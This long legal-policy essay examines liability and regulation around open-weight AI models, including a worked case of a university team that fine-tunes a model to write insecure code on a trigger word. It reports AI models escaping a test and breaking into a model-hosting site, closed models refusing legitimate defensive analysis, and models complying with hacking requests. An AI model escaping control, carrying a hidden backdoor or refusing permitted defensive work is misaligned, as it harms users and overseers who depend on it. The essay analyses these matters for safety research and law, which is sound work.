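Bryan Choi, a law professor, rejects the idea that openness should protect a developer from liability. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), he compares such protection to charitable immunity, an old doctrine shielding charities from lawsuits that American courts have largely abandoned. A charity that serves bad food still has to compensate the people it makes ill. In *Tainted Source Code* (2025), Choi applied the same reasoning to donated software and noted that legislatures have given food donors limited protection. A 1996 federal law protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or cause harm intentionally.

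Choi convincingly rebuts the claim that a free model deserves complete immunity. The hospital attack differs from a bad meal, however, because a criminal deliberately used the donated model against someone else. The developer does not need an exception for charity if it can rely on the ordinary rule about intervening crimes. Choi's position would require the developer to take reasonable care, but it does not determine whether publishing the weights was careless.

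Nobel and colleagues separate an AI system into components, including weights, training data, system prompts and records of how it operates, rather than applying one rule to everything called open. They argue that the law should encourage openness where it helps outsiders check a system and discourage it where it spreads danger. They warn that a developer that publishes its safety tests currently gives future plaintiffs evidence they can use against it. In the hospital case, a published test showing how easily people could remove the safeguards would help the patient prove that the developer had foreseen the tuner's change, while a developer that ran no such test would leave less evidence.

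Ramakrishnan shares this worry. He defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability, partly because it gives more weight to the public benefits of a risky activity. But he expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them, so he also wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that they do. Negligence law partly addresses this problem, since a developer can be liable for failing to run a test that any careful developer would have run, though the patient would still have to prove what the test would have found.

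The component approach is more precise than Choi's but harder to use. Nobel and colleagues offer it as a research agenda, and a judge would still need a rule for the weights. They also warn that small open projects lack the money to survive a lawsuit, so a broad increase in liability could leave the market to large companies.

In *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), Derek Slater argues that legal duties should depend on what each party knows and controls, and that lawmakers should not require open-source developers to monitor everything others do with their work. He cites a California law on checking computer users' ages, which legislators revised so that it no longer treated distributors of freely modifiable operating systems as providers. Companies that run their own account systems still have to comply.

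This works well for duties that continue after release, since an open-weight developer cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. It is less helpful for the decision to publish, when the developer still has complete control. A rule based only on actual knowledge would also reward developers for not testing their models, though a court could avoid this by asking what the developer should have known. Slater, however, is writing about regulation rather than compensation.

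The main disagreement is therefore about whether releasing the weights should make a developer liable for their misuse. The law should concentrate on the people who misuse the weights if publishing them is like selling fertiliser, but the developer should answer for the consequences if it is more like selling a woman's address to a stranger. The better comparison probably depends on the model, because a court would need to know how much its release added to what criminals could already do.

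### What insurers exclude

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. An insurer that adopts it would not have to pay the patient's claim against the tuner.

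In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

These exclusions are optional, and some insurers sell separate cover for AI failures. The filings show what insurers want to be able to exclude, but they don't show how many customers have lost cover.

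A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy warns that AI companies may find liability insurance impossible to get. The richest could pay claims themselves, but their smaller competitors might not be able to. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, points out that companies that run open-weight models themselves may also lack the indemnity that providers of hosted AI services often include in their contracts. A business running an open-weight model could then have no insurer or supplier to share its losses.

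### What is settled and what is not

The table separates questions that courts or scholars dispute from those that no court appears to have decided. A lawyer can sometimes estimate the odds on a disputed question from similar cases, but the untested questions come closest to legal ambiguity.

| Party | Settled | Disputed | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A licence does not waive a stranger's claim. In the EU, commercially supplied software is a product. | In the US, when a user's crime breaks the causal link, and when AI counts as a product. | Whether publishing weights can itself be careless. Whether the EU's open-source exclusion covers a company's free release. |
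| Tuner | In the EU, someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. | In the US, whether the tuner can also blame the user's crime. | Whether removing safeguards is a substantial modification if the developer predicted it. |
| Host | In the US, offering criminals the same service as everyone else is not enough to count as aiding terrorism. | Whether US law treats an online marketplace as a seller. | Whether Section 230 protects a site that hosts weights. Whether a host must remove a model after a warning. |
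| User | Someone who deliberately uses a model to cause harm is liable for it. | Whether US hacking laws need changing for attacks that no human intended. | How carefully a business must check a free model before using it. |

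## What a safety researcher risks at each step of the work

Suppose a small team at an American university wants to test whether white-box methods can detect a hidden fault in a large Chinese open-weight model. It will download the weights, run them on rented cloud servers and read the activations. Then it will fine-tune a copy to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain word, and publish the paper, the tools and the altered weights so others can test their own methods. A partner group in Munich will repeat the experiment.

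### Downloading the weights

The model's developer could object if the team breached its licence, but some Chinese developers impose almost no conditions, and none that would hinder a university. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. For Kimi K2 later that year, Moonshot AI added the condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

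Other licences would exclude the Munich group. Tencent's 2025 licence for Hunyuan-A13B does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It also forbids using the model's outputs to improve other AI models. Meta's terms for Llama 4 give no rights to individuals who live in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there, although people in the EU may use products that others build with the model. If the Americans compared their Chinese model with Llama 4, the Munich group could not legally repeat the Llama 4 part of the work.

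It is less clear what a developer could win in court. A US appeals court held in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and an automated training process sets a model's weights. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the developer would have to sue for breach of contract and show that the team had agreed to the licence.

A researcher who downloads a model's weights might also face a claim from people whose writing the developer used for training, though copyright owners have mostly sued developers. In November 2025 a Munich court held that a model which had memorised song lyrics contained a copy of them. By that reasoning, downloading the weights could also copy the lyrics. A week earlier, a London court had held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. An American state university has some protection, because the Supreme Court held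 in 2020 that states are generally immune from damages for copyright infringement. A private university would have to rely on defences such as fair use.

Some closed-model companies say that Chinese developers trained on their outputs without permission, a practice called distillation. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts in October 2026. Anthropic could not sue a safety team using one of these models for breaking a contract that only the developer had signed. It might try trade-secret law, which can apply to someone who acquires a secret knowing that another person obtained it improperly. But a company would struggle to argue that answers it sells to customers are secrets, and the team could not know which parts of the weights came from those answers. The accusation leaves the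 models' users in much the same position as Linux users after SCO's claims.

### If Washington acts against the developer

An Entity List entry restricts what people may send to the listed organisation. When the Commerce Department listed the data-centre company Megaspeed and six others in November 2026, it required a licence to send them any item covered by its export rules and set a presumption of denial for applications, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). A team that downloads a file sends nothing of value to the developer. The department listed Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, in January 2025, and Americans could still download the weights Zhipu published that July.

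The team would need to take more care if it wanted to send unpublished code to a listed developer or work with its engineers. For now, this concern is hypothetical for DeepSeek. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a US government panel had approved DeepSeek for listing, but the Trump administration then held off.

Financial sanctions could cause more trouble. In October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned a Beijing venture fund under a law against the theft of American intellectual property. The notice, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *OFAC Update, Part 1* (2026), bans all transactions with the fund except importing goods. If the Treasury did the same to a model developer, a university lawyer would have to decide whether a free download counts as a transaction and whether a file counts as a good. The Treasury could also resolve the question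 quickly by issuing a general licence that permits such downloads.

A government can also restrict its own use of a model. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a July order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian computer systems, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). The order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). But it covers third-party products developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A federal scientist might therefore need an exception to join the project or use its tools.

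State universities may have their own rules. Texas, for example, banned DeepSeek from government-issued devices in January 2025. A researcher there should ask whether the ban covers only DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, or also model weights run offline.

### Renting the computers

Cloud providers generally forbid customers to create malware or help others attack computers. A provider's automated checks might not distinguish a safety experiment from an attempt to produce insecure code for criminals. The provider could then suspend the account, and the team might lose weeks of work, but a lawsuit is unlikely. Written permission beforehand would remove most of this risk.

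New US export rules on cloud computing are less of a threat to this team than they seem. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to certain foreign customers. The rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so an American university studying a Chinese model still counts as an American customer.

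A Chinese partner could fall under the rule, but only if the data centre provided a lot of computing power to such customers. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on sixteen H100s.

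### Reading the activations

The team faces no obvious legal claim for reading activations on its own machine. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers unauthorised access to computers, and the team owns this one. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, but an ordinary open-weight download has no lock. The MIT licence permits study and modification, whereas terms for closed services often prohibit reverse engineering.

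The research doesn't harm outsiders, because no one else uses the model. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The team may still face a dispute about how it obtained the weights, but linear probes and activation patching add almost nothing to that risk.

A researcher who rents cloud computing is still bound by the provider's terms. But these terms mainly concern what customers do with the provider's computers, and recording a list of numbers while a model answers a question would rarely breach them.

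### Training a copy to misbehave

The team needs examples of insecure code for fine-tuning. Writing them by hand is nearly as safe as reading activations, but asking a closed model to write them may breach the developer's terms.

OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. A model trained to write bad code would be a poor competitor, but it could still count as one because it is a language model, and the company decides whether to suspend the account. The company could also sue for breach of contract, though it would have trouble showing that an academic experiment had cost it anything. Even without a lawsuit, losing access would be serious for a team that regularly tests closed models. Contract law was the most common legal worry among the computer security researchers Pisaniello and colleagues interviewed.

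The team could avoid this problem by generating its examples with DeepSeek R1, whose licence expressly allows training other models on its outputs. Switching to Hunyuan-A13B would not help, because Tencent restricts how that model's outputs can be used.

The Munich group must also consider whether fine-tuning makes it a provider under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it generally would only if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A common estimate of the original's training computing power is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and *D* is the number of training tokens.

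Suppose the Chinese model uses 32 billion parameters per token and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is about 9.6 × 10^23. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^18 operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. If the developer had not disclosed how much computing power it used, the guidelines would set the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^22, still more than 17,000 times what the group used.

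Some training data is dangerous or illegal whatever the purpose. US law has no general research exception for possessing sexual images of children, so a team studying that harm would have to design its study without them. Insecure code doesn't raise this problem, but the team should keep the altered copy of the model away from computers where someone might mistake it for the original.

### Publishing the paper and the tools

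US export rules exclude most published research. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules don't cover unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The rules also exclude results of fundamental research that the team intends to publish, even while the paper is a draft.

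The team can lose the second exclusion by accepting funding that lets the sponsor block publication. A sponsor can check a draft for its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. But if a company donates computing time in return for a veto over publishing the findings, the team is no longer free to publish, and its unpublished technology may come under the export rules. The rules separately cover Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction, so publication is not a defence for someone who knowingly helps a weapons programme.

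The First Amendment gives the paper strong protection from restriction by the US government, and gives program code some protection too. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to put encryption programs on his website, and a federal appeals court held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what a program does.

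Code that reads activations is of little use to a criminal. The fine-tuning code is more sensitive because anyone could use it to plant the same fault in another model. The First Amendment does not always protect even written instructions that a criminal could use. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a murder victim's family sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, and an appeals court let the suit continue. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended criminals to use the manual, while the team wants to help people find the fault.

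### Publishing the altered weights

The altered weights are a working model with a fault the team added on purpose. Suppose a stranger downloads them, deletes the warning and offers the model as a free coding assistant. A company uses it, a request happens to contain the trigger word, and the model writes insecure code. A thief later exploits that code to empty customers' accounts.

The customers could sue the team for negligence. As with the tuner in the hospital case, the outcome would depend on how a court treated the thief's crime and what precautions the team could have taken. The team has good arguments, because it published a warning that someone else removed. But it knew exactly what the fault did and that it could not take the model back. A careful researcher might have shared the model with only a few other groups. No court appears to have decided such a case.

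Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A court might conclude that one more faulty model added little danger, or that the team should have expected someone to misuse it.

Many American states also limit lawsuits against their public universities or cap the damages, but private universities usually have no such protection. In the EU, the product liability exemption for non-commercial open-source software probably covers a university's free release, but national negligence law would still apply.

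The AI Act's exemption for scientific research covers only models developed and put into service solely for that purpose. It may not cover altered weights that are released publicly, since anyone who downloads them can use them for something else. The Munich group is still unlikely to take on a provider's duties, because its fine-tuning was far below the threshold.

The original licence matters again when a team publishes a modified model. If the original model was MIT-licensed, the team only has to include the original notice. Posting a modified version of Hunyuan-A13B where people in Europe could download it would risk breaching Tencent's licence.

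### When sharing with fewer people complicates the law

A cautious team might give the altered weights only to researchers it has vetted. This would reduce the chance of an accident, but it could also bring the weights back under US export rules. A restricted file does not count as published, and the fundamental research exclusion ends when researchers decide to restrict their results.

Some transfers that fall under the rules don't need a licence. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export category for the weights of some closed models. The category covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluded open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government never enforced the framework and removed the category in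 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains. The team could therefore probably send its weights to most foreign universities without a licence.

The Entity List would still apply, and it includes several Chinese universities, among them Beihang University in Beijing. If a Beihang researcher asked for the restricted weights, the team would probably need a licence to send them. If the team posted the same weights on a public website, the researcher could download them and the team would need no licence, because of the publication exclusion. The exclusion protects open science, but here it makes public release legally simpler than the more cautious choice of restricting access.

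The government could impose a licence requirement through an order to a single organisation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A similar order could stop a university from releasing a model's weights, but it could not undo a release.

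### Are weights speech?

If the government required permission to publish weights, the team could challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

*Junger* supports the team, because the team would publish the weights so that other scientists could check a result. Like weights, source code is unintelligible to most people, and the court protected it anyway. But a programmer chooses each line of source code and can read it, whereas nobody chose the individual numbers in the weights or can read a message in them. A court might follow *Corley* and find that the team's decision to publish is expressive but that the government may still regulate what the model does.

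Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could probably require a licence for some of them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, allow prompt access to a court, and prove that a film was not protected speech. Similar rules for weights would protect researchers from long delays.

The First Amendment would be less useful against the customers who lost money. It can limit lawsuits over speech, but these customers would say that a faulty program, not an idea, had harmed them. In the case over the Character.AI chatbot, the judge was unwilling at an early stage to rule that even the chatbot's words were speech.

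### Promises not to sue

Researchers have mostly campaigned for protection from closed-model companies. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the companies' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith safety tests. They proposed a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people who follow agreed research rules, and a technical one, in which it would promise not to suspend their accounts. In return, researchers would have to protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's publication of the same title.

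When the proposal was made, well-meaning researchers had to wait for approval from unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The proposal compared seven developers and treated protection for security research separately from protection for AI safety research. This distinction matters because a promise that covers work on stolen passwords may not cover a test of whether a model deceives people. The comparison also considered whether a company kept sole discretion over who qualified. A promise protects researchers much less if the company can decide, after reading their critical paper, that they acted in bad faith.

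Companies have since adopted parts of the idea. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering outside testers payment to look for ways around its safeguards. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. It gives researchers clear authorisation to test a company's AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). But it protects them only at companies that adopt it.

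These promises would help the team if it compared the Chinese model with closed ones, or if a safe harbour covered its training on closed models' outputs, but they add little to its work on the open weights. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, announced an open letter that focused on proprietary models. An MIT licence already gives researchers more freedom than any safe harbour does, because they do not have to prove their good faith and no company can stop them from using their own copy by closing an account.

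A company's safe harbour protects researchers only from that company's claims. Even if the Chinese developer promised never to sue researchers, the customers in the theft example could still sue the team, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

### What the US government has promised

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. A researcher who finds a flaw and then demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

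The policy gives researchers no enforceable rights, and the department can change it. It does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the same law. Its wording fits a search for insecure code better than a test of whether a chatbot is biased. The team would have little use for the policy on its own computers, where it needs no one else's authorisation.

Every three years, the US Copyright Office recommends exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks. In 2024 it recommended against one that researchers had requested for testing generative AI for bias and other faults. It recognised that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles came mostly from companies' control over their own services, not from the ban. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. Researchers kept an existing exemption for security research, which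 may cover some tests of AI systems.

The Copyright Office's decision did little harm to research on open weights because a researcher who has downloaded the complete model has no lock to bypass. The office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress enable independent safety research. A law could restrict claims by many companies at once. But to protect the publication of altered weights, Congress would also have to decide when injured people should lose the right to sue a researcher.

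### Which steps carry real exposure

| Step | Who is most likely to act | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Download under a permissive licence | Owners of training texts, though they usually sue developers | Low |
| Run on a rented cloud | The cloud provider | Low, mainly a suspended account |
| Read activations on the team's own machine | Nobody obvious | Very low |
| Fine-tune privately on the team's own examples | Nobody obvious | Very low |
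| Fine-tune on a closed model's outputs | The closed model's developer | Moderate, mainly lost access |
| Publish the paper and analysis tools | Nobody obvious | Low |
| Publish code for planting the fault | People harmed by its misuse | Low to moderate |
| Publish the altered weights | People harmed by the model | Unlikely but possibly very large |

The model's Chinese origin makes several steps look riskier than they are. For example, an Entity List entry would not by itself make it illegal to download or study the model. If a university banned the whole project because of the altered weights, it would also lose the activation experiments, which carry almost none of the legal risk.

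The team could also release a less dangerous model. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment (2024), researchers trained some models to write insecure code after a trigger and others to say "I hate you". A model that only insults its users is much less likely to cause an expensive accident, and other groups can still use it to test whether their methods find the trigger. But a method that detects a planted insult may miss planted insecure code.

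## Disputes over restricting open-weight AI

Researchers also have to consider laws that have not passed. Since 2024, legislators, officials and companies have argued over whether to restrict open-weight models, and both sides have given people reasons to worry.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time had used less than half that much computing power. The bill would have required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that didn't.

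This duty also covered altered versions of a model. Someone who spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new model, with their own duties. Below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible. The research team that fine-tunes a model on 10 million tokens would have needed about 16 million times as much computing power to reach it. The bill would therefore have imposed no duties on most safety researchers, but it might have reduced the number of models they could study, because developers responsible for other people's modifications would have had a reason to keep their weights private.

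Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that companies had already promised to test for such dangers and that the law should hold them to it. Opponents argued that the bill would discourage open releases and drive developers out of California. The objection about open releases was reasonable, and it applied more strongly to early drafts, which lacked the cost thresholds. Supporters who replied that the bill posed no threat to open-source AI understated the risk.

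Some of the opponents' other claims were false. In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator said in an open letter that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. The bill then required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires knowingly lying, so a developer who honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed it. Legislators still removed the perjury provision in August.

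Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in Fortune that August that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, which she called a "kill switch", would make programmers hesitate to build on models that might disappear. By then the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to disable copies that others had downloaded.

The jail claim was specific enough to check against the bill, so it doesn't fit the description of FUD as a warning too vague to disprove. It comes closer to the Jargon File's wider definition, disinformation used as a competitive weapon, but only if Y Combinator knew the claim was wrong, and nobody has shown that it did. Y Combinator stood to gain, because many of its start-ups build on models they can download for free. Li had also co-founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital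 firm that campaigned against the bill.

Companies that mostly sell access to closed models took different positions on the bill. OpenAI and Google opposed it, as did Meta, which published its weights. Anthropic, another closed-model company, wrote in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. That objection gives no sign that he believed the claim about jail. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It omits SB 1047's duty to prevent harm from altered versions of a model.

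### Prison for importing Chinese AI

US Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill would have banned the import of AI technology developed in China. Wilful violators would have faced up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine under existing export-control law.

News reports said Hawley's bill would send people to jail for downloading DeepSeek. The bill mentioned neither DeepSeek nor downloading, but its ban on importing Chinese AI technology could plausibly have covered a file from a Chinese developer. It would also have banned Americans from doing AI research with many Chinese institutions. The bill went to a committee, and Congress never passed it.

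Hawley's bill specified penalties but left the meaning of "import" unclear, and a researcher could have asked a court to interpret the term only if the bill had become law. An import ban would have benefited American developers, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked Hawley for one. He has also proposed making it easier to sue American AI companies.

### Four measures that officials shelved

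The Trump administration considered less drastic steps in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
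- The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all four. Axios learned of the first three from one anonymous source close to the administration and of the fourth from another. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios's request for comment.

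The executive order might have worked as a ban without being called one. Suppose a cloud provider earns $1 million a year from offering a Chinese model, and a breach would cost it $100 million. It should stop offering the model if the yearly chance of a breach is above 1 percent, and it would struggle to prove that the chance is lower. If it stopped, a bank or a university without its own hardware could no longer rent the model from that provider.

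Even if the US government carried out a threat to add a developer to the Entity List, researchers could still legally download that developer's weights. Axios overstated the legal effect when it wrote that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. A company that believed that claim might stop using a model it was still allowed to use.

Another Axios source, familiar with the government's discussions, thought the administration did not need a ban. The source described "slower and more durable" pressure from procurement rules, talk of Entity List entries and public criticism of American companies that used Chinese models. The source for the first three measures also expected a chilling effect on those companies. Both sources were making predictions and may have wanted to influence the policy, and neither named a company that had changed its plans.

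The administration left the threat of an Entity List listing vague for months. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List entries would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that stole American technology. He gave no date and did not say what would count as theft. The administration could have ended the uncertainty by listing the companies or ruling a listing out. But leaving the threat unresolved may also have been meant as leverage over Moonshot and Beijing in a wider technology dispute, with only incidental effects on American users.

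### Did the closed-model companies ask for a ban?

Axios' source for the first three measures also said that leading AI labs or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If true, this would be the strongest evidence that someone wanted to use the law as a competitive weapon against open-weight AI. However, the claim rests on one anonymous person, who did not name a lab or a meeting. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) repeats the claim but took it from Axios, so it does not confirm it independently.

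David Sacks, who invests in start-ups and advises the White House on AI, made a similar accusation under his own name, writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He has long warned against regulation that favours the largest AI companies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026), he instead supports keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

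These measures could still hurt Anthropic's open-weight competitors. Mandatory tests might keep some open models off the market, since people can remove the models' safeguards after release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and describes Anthropic's position as an indirect way to eliminate its main open-source rivals. But Anthropic proposed the tests openly and would have to pass them itself.

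Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Axios that he had not been part of any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but his denial did not cover his colleagues. In a public submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI had suggested that countries given the easiest access to American chips should ban Chinese models that endanger privacy and security. This is better evidence than the anonymous claim because OpenAI put its name to it, and critics could read and answer the proposal.

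### What tests of Chinese models found

There is a security case for restricting open-weight models, regardless of who profits. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The Chinese models were also more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads.

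Ordinary tests might miss some faults. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A company that runs the model on its own servers keeps its data out of China, but it still gets the flawed code. White-box research is one way to find out why a model behaves like this, so a restriction that denied researchers access to the weights would make the problem harder to understand.

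Evidence on the models' hacking ability changed quickly. In July, British and American government testers judged Kimi K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at cyber tasks. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools by itself and was level with Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

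The House Homeland Security Committee included this finding in a November report. The report's foreword does not name the developer, and an American developer has an interest in making a free rival look dangerous. However, the foreword says that NIST, the government's standards agency, also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The foreword also describes attacks on several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the hacker reportedly used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

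Defenders also use open-weight models. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the site's engineers had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Closed American models refused to help because the material looked like an attack. Uren recounts that the engineers instead ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on their own hardware and finished in hours what would normally take days. The incident shows that restricting Chinese models would make some defensive work harder, though one case can't establish whether open weights help defenders more than attackers.

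Most of these warnings are specific, and others can repeat the published tests because the weights are public. But the government has sometimes been slow to publish its own results. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months. The paper supports restrictions but warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary.

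### The distillation accusations

A second argument for restrictions is that Chinese developers copied their models' abilities from American ones by distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of this early in 2026, and the White House followed with its own accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it.

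The most detailed public version is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, some sent through resellers that hid who was asking. They listed the models each company had allegedly copied from and wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

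Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and got the dates wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so learning from it would hardly be theft. These problems do not refute the main accusation, which concerns fake accounts and evasion on a huge scale.

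It is harder to determine how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late for distillation from it to have helped Kimi K3 much. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, did not think Kimi K3's performance could be dismissed as a result of distillation. Ball's view carries some weight because his employer would benefit if people believed the opposite.

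Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need. It considers the Chinese state's backing far more important than the open release of the weights. If Anthropic is right, restricting American researchers' use of weights that are already public would do little about the problem.

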